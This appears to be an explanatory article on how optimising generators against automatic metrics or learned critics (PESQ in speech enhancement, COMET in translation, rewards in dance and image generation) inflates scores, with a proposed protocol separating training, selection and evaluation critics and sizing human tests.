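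The failure showed up in some other metrics. SI-SDR is the ratio, in decibels, of the power of the clean speech in a recording to the power of everything else. It fell from 8.4 for the noisy recordings to −19.8 for the network's output, where the distortion had about 95 times the power of the speech. POLQA, the official successor to PESQ, fell from 3.11 to 1.46. But adding only an intelligibility metric would not have exposed the failure, since ESTOI, which measures intelligibility, rose from 0.79 to 0.84. A speech recogniser also made about as many errors as before.

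The team trained a second network to raise PESQ while lowering SI-SDR, and it learned to insert a loud click at the start of each recording. To test the click alone, they replaced only the first value of each noisy recording with a large number, typically 666. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time.

The click raises the PESQ score because PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings using their total power. The click greatly increases the power of the noisy recording, so PESQ underestimates the differences that follow. PESQ then analyses the sound in short windows that fade to zero at the edges, which removes the click. A more robust estimate of loudness fixed this flaw in the differentiable version, but the first network had exploited other flaws.

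#### PESQ as one loss among several

Practical systems usually combine PESQ with other losses. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested whether this prevents the problem. They compared three versions of a diffusion-based model that differed in the weight on a PESQ loss. These are the averages on test recordings similar to the training data:

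| Measure | Noisy speech | No PESQ loss | Moderate PESQ loss | Strong PESQ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| COVL (overall quality) | 2.74 | 3.53 | 4.21 | 4.33 |
| POLQA | 3.23 | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| Distill-MOS | 3.64 | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.73 |
| SI-SDR (dB) | 8.44 | 19.43 | 13.21 | 7.70 |

With the strong PESQ loss, the model's output had a lower SI-SDR than the noisy recordings. SI-SDR does not model human hearing, so this alone doesn't prove that the speech sounded worse.

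Twelve audio experts compared the three versions in a blind test, choosing between pairs of recordings. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, which gave strengths of 0.534 for the version without a PESQ loss, 0.371 for the moderate version and 0.095 for the strong one. A version's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The fit implies that listeners choose the version without a PESQ loss over the moderate version 59% of the time and over the strong one 85% of the time, and that they choose the moderate version over the strong one 80% of the time.

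Listeners' preference depended on the recordings. On recordings similar to the training data, they liked the version trained without a PESQ loss about as much as the version trained with a moderate one. On a harder, unfamiliar set, the win rate of the version without the loss was about 15 percentage points higher than on the familiar recordings. A moderate PESQ loss may therefore do little harm on data like the training set, but there is no sign that it helped.

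The team also retrained a second system, SEMamba, with and without a loss from a learned critic. The critic imitates PESQ and keeps learning while SEMamba trains, as in MetricGAN. Adding this loss raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on familiar recordings but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on unfamiliar ones, where the critic's predictions had become poor. On those recordings, enhancement without the critic loss raised true PESQ from 1.24 to 2.21, but the critic's estimate rose only from 1.61 to 1.78.

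Listeners again preferred the version trained without the critic, with a p-value of 0.030. If 30 recordings from each set were judged three times each, there were 180 comparisons, and the p-value corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. Several people judged the same recordings, so the judgements were not fully independent, and the p-value probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

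#### One metric under four names

Speech papers often report PESQ beside three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, each a weighted sum of simpler measures that include PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounts for 59% of the variance in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL. When all four scores improve, they therefore mostly reflect the same improvement in PESQ rather than four separate ones.

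### Interference between related metrics

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied the same problem in machine translation and named it metric interference. Normally, a metric $M$ scores a system's translation $h(x)$ of a source text $x$, often with the help of a reference translation $r$:

$$M(x,\ h(x),\ r)$$

Under interference, a metric $M'$ has already influenced the translation:

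$$M(x,\ h(x; M'),\ r)$$

$M'$ can be $M$ itself or another metric that shares some of its errors. The influence is direct if $M'$ is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect if it affects the system's weights through training or data selection.

In the main experiment, a language model produced 20 candidate translations of each sentence. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then used a metric to score each candidate against the others, as if they were reference translations, and selected the one with the best average score. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and BLEURT are neural networks trained to score translations, while chrF counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference. The results are for English to Chinese, and higher scores are better for every metric except MetricX,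 where lower is better.

| Choice of translation | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.38 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Choosing translations by COMET improved three of the other neural scores but lowered chrF by about 3.5 points. We cannot tell from the averages alone whether the translations improved in ways that chrF misses or whether the neural metrics share COMET's errors.

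To separate the two explanations, Pombal and colleagues looked at individual translations. When they replaced the model with a larger one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they instead chose translations by COMET, COMET rose while chrF fell for about a third of sentences. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing translations by BLEURT distorted COMET similarly but less.

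They also compared COMET with human scores from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition, and found the same distortion. One entry that had used COMET to choose its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

#### Correlation does not measure independence

An evaluation metric that correlates weakly with the training metric is not necessarily independent of it. On the WMT23 English-to-Chinese test set, COMET correlated less with CometKiwi (0.56) than with chrF (0.67), but choosing by COMET raised CometKiwi and lowered chrF.

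The correlation between two metrics reflects both how well they measure quality and how many errors they share. Perfect metrics would agree completely without misleading anyone, but even a moderate correlation may come from overrating the same bad translations. It is therefore more useful to check whether the second metric still agrees with human judgements after the output has been optimised for the first.

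Interference through training data was less consistent. Pombal and colleagues used each of three metrics to select 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, then trained a small language model on each selection. For English to Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. In the other three directions, xCOMET scored the model trained on CometKiwi's selection above the one trained on its own. Filtering training data with a metric can therefore bias that metric's scores, but the bias was not always large enough to determine the ranking.

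#### When the metrics disagree with people

A fall in chrF does not prove that translations got worse. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the one CometKiwi scored highest. BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, levelled off and then fell slightly beyond about 16 to 32 candidates. But when four bilingual annotators rated translations of 50 English-to-Japanese segments, choosing from 1,024 candidates raised the average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 out of 100 for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 69.4 to 74.6 for a 72-billion-parameter model.

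For English to Icelandic, the neural metrics also rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, but the translations increasingly mixed Icelandic with unrelated languages. In one example, CometKiwi gave a single random translation a score of 0.30 and the best of 1,024 a score of 0.80, although the second was almost entirely in Chinese. Here, the sharp fall in chrF++ for all but the largest model correctly reflected the decline in translation quality.

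The neural metrics produced the same result in both languages, but human judgments matched it only for Japanese. Several of those metrics were related to CometKiwi, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates the score a translation would have received without interference. To correct COMET, it works as follows:

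1. Collect translations from one or more systems that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each COMET score from the other scores.
3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the forest's prediction in place of COMET's score.

If COMET gives a translation 90 but translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 86, the corrected score is about 86. The correction does not use the affected system's own COMET scores. In effect, the method takes a flexible average of the other metrics, converted to COMET's scale, and it needs no new human ratings.

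They tested it by comparing the WMT24 entry that used COMET with the other systems. For systems $i$ and $j$, let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value for a human preference and $p^m_{ij}$ the p-value for the metric's preference. The metric's mark for that pair is

$$1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|$$

so it does well if it ranks the systems as people do, with similar confidence. Averaged over all such pairs and languages, the correction scored 0.8278 and unadjusted COMET 0.8277. Among the strongest systems, it scored 0.6846 against 0.6775. MetricX and xCOMET did no better than COMET on either comparison, so switching to a single different metric would not have helped.

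About 60% of the gain among the strongest systems came from one language pair, Japanese to Chinese. The correction raised the metric's score for that pair from 0.22 to 0.27, so the metric still disagreed with people most of the time. In six of the 11 language pairs, the correction left the metric's score on the strongest systems unchanged to four decimal places.

A better choice of inputs may help more. With only reference-based metrics as inputs, and every other available system as training data, the mark over all systems rose to 0.8656. But the team chose this combination as the best of 18 by comparing them with the human ratings, so the gain would probably be smaller in a new competition.

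Using MINTADJUST also requires knowing which metric interfered and having systems and metrics that the interference did not affect. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the other metrics are usually somewhat inflated too. If these metrics all share an error, as in the Icelandic example, the corrected score will contain it too. The correction is worth trying when no human test is possible, but the evidence does not support using it to replace one.

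### An evaluation protocol

The following steps would prevent most of these problems:

1. Before training, assign every critic and metric to training, selection or evaluation. Data filtering, hyperparameter tuning and early stopping all count as selection.
2. Choose evaluation critics that differ from the others in training data, architecture and raters.
3. Report the training critic's score only as a check that the optimisation worked.
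4. Compare the tuned generator with the untuned one, and with a copy that had the same extra training without the critic.
5. Finish with a blind human test in which raters see the request, and state the number of samples, raters and judgements.

The second step is the hardest, because critics that share ratings or a pretrained network tend to share errors. An evaluation critic also has to be accurate on output as good as the tuned generator's. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which discusses training and evaluation critics together, warns that critics get harder to test as the systems they judge improve. Consistent with this, the neural metrics at WMT24 matched human judgement less well among the strongest systems.

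*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) is an example of careful automatic evaluation. Its team trained a language model to write job-search queries, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. For evaluation, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a different marking guide and tested on profiles from other countries. They reported the training judge's scores separately, as secondary results.

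They also treated differences smaller than 0.03 as ties, because that was the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around one system's average. For the difference between two independent averages, the half-width is $0.03 \times \sqrt2 \approx 0.042$. One reported decline, of 0.036, exceeds the first threshold but not the second. It may still be real, because scoring both systems on the same profiles can reduce the uncertainty, but checking this requires a confidence interval for the difference itself.

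A study can keep its training and evaluation critics separate and still have a weak human test. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an image generator trained with a reward that checked whether requested text was legible, and evaluated with three other measures. For the human test, one author compared images for the first 30 prompts, once each. With 30 comparisons and no ties, one system has to win at least 21 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. An author may also recognise the method's typical look, even with the labels hidden.

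#### Competitions and leaderboards

When a challenge discloses the metric it uses to rank systems, every participant has an incentive to optimise for it. This can bias comparisons between systems, so Ochiai and colleagues recommend that challenges keep their ranking predictors secret.

Keeping a metric secret protects it only while participants cannot learn which outputs score well on it. If they can submit many entries and see each score, they can select for the hidden metric without knowing what it is. Scores on a hidden metric may also rise when participants optimise a public metric from the same family. Organisers can limit submissions, release the metric after the deadline, and use a different one the following year.

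### Reading a paper that broke the rule

A paper that reports an optimised score can still contain good evidence. In *Skeleton2Stage*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned EDGE, a model that generates dances to music. They rewarded a small foot-ground deviation (FGD), the distance between the body's lowest joint and the ground, and also used FGD as an evaluation metric. Another reward measured how well a simulated body could imitate the dance, and a third favoured fast movement to stop the model from generating frozen poses.

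Their results look different once we add each measure's role in the tuning. Lower is better for the first three measures.

| Measure | Role in tuning | EDGE | Tuned EDGE | Real dance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-ground deviation (FGD) | Reward, and guidance during generation | 11.85 | 2.52 | 4.95 |
| Body parts passing through each other | Discouraged by the simulator reward | 176.44 | 90.38 | 135.27 |
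| Physical foot contact | Not a reward, but related to FGD | 0.87 | 0.34 | 1.47 |
| Beat alignment | None | 0.285 | 0.299 | 0.229 |

The 79% fall in FGD is the most striking result but the least informative. Most of the fall came from guidance rather than training, since FGD was still 10.64 with the FGD reward but without guidance. Guidance pushes the lowest joint towards the ground while the model generates a dance, so the low FGD mainly confirms that guidance works as intended.

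The tuned model has better values on all three physical measures than those in the column for real dance, which implies that its dances are more physically plausible than real ones. But when 40 people compared its dances with real ones, they judged the real dance more physically plausible 57.5% of the time. That margin is small enough to be chance, but it gives no support to what the metrics imply.

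The best evidence is the comparison with EDGE, in which people preferred the tuned model's dance overall 70% of the time and found it more physically plausible 77.5% of the time. All the percentages in the study are multiples of 2.5%, so each seems to be based on 40 judgements. If so, the 70% result is 28 wins out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%.

MotionCritic, which was not used in this tuning, also scored the tuned model much higher, at 2.26 compared with −4.10. If every pair of dances differed by that much, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that 99.8% of people prefer the tuned one. MotionCritic's scores correctly ranked the tuned model higher, but read this way they would have greatly overstated the improvement.

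The claim that tuning improved the dances is therefore still supported without the FGD column, but the results do not show that foot contact became nearly five times as realistic.

### When a human test seems too expensive

A final human test needs far fewer judgements than a critic's training set. This weakens the usual objection that human tests cost too much, which is also why people train critics. The table gives the number of independent comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level, assuming no ties. The times assume 20 seconds per comparison.

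| True preference for the tuned generator | Comparisons | Rating time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 16 minutes |
| 60% | 194 | 65 minutes |
| 55% | 783 | 4.4 hours |

The MotionCritic team collected answers to 18,260 questions to train their critic. A test with 194 comparisons is about 1% as large. Recruiting and instructing raters takes extra time, but a team that has the resources to tune a generator can usually run one test of the final result.

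Collecting judgements on different samples is better than collecting repeated ratings of the same few. If three people judge every pair and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, it takes twice as many judgements to reach the same precision as with one judgement per pair.

The objection is stronger when a team has dozens of checkpoints to compare, or when few people are qualified to judge, as with translation into a language with few speakers. A validation critic can then narrow the choice, so people only need to compare the final candidate with the untuned generator.

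If critic scores are the only evidence, the claim has to be narrow. A higher score from the training critic shows that the optimisation worked. If a separate critic's score also rises, the gain is not confined to the training critic, but the two may still share errors. Even without any optimisation, a critic can be unreliable for comparing systems. Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, measured how often learned speech critics prefer the same enhancement system as listeners do. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 76.8%, depending on the critic.

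A paper without a human test can report that the tuned generator scores higher on a named critic that was not used in training or selection. It should give the size of the gain, its confidence interval and any measures that got worse, but it should not claim that people would prefer the output.
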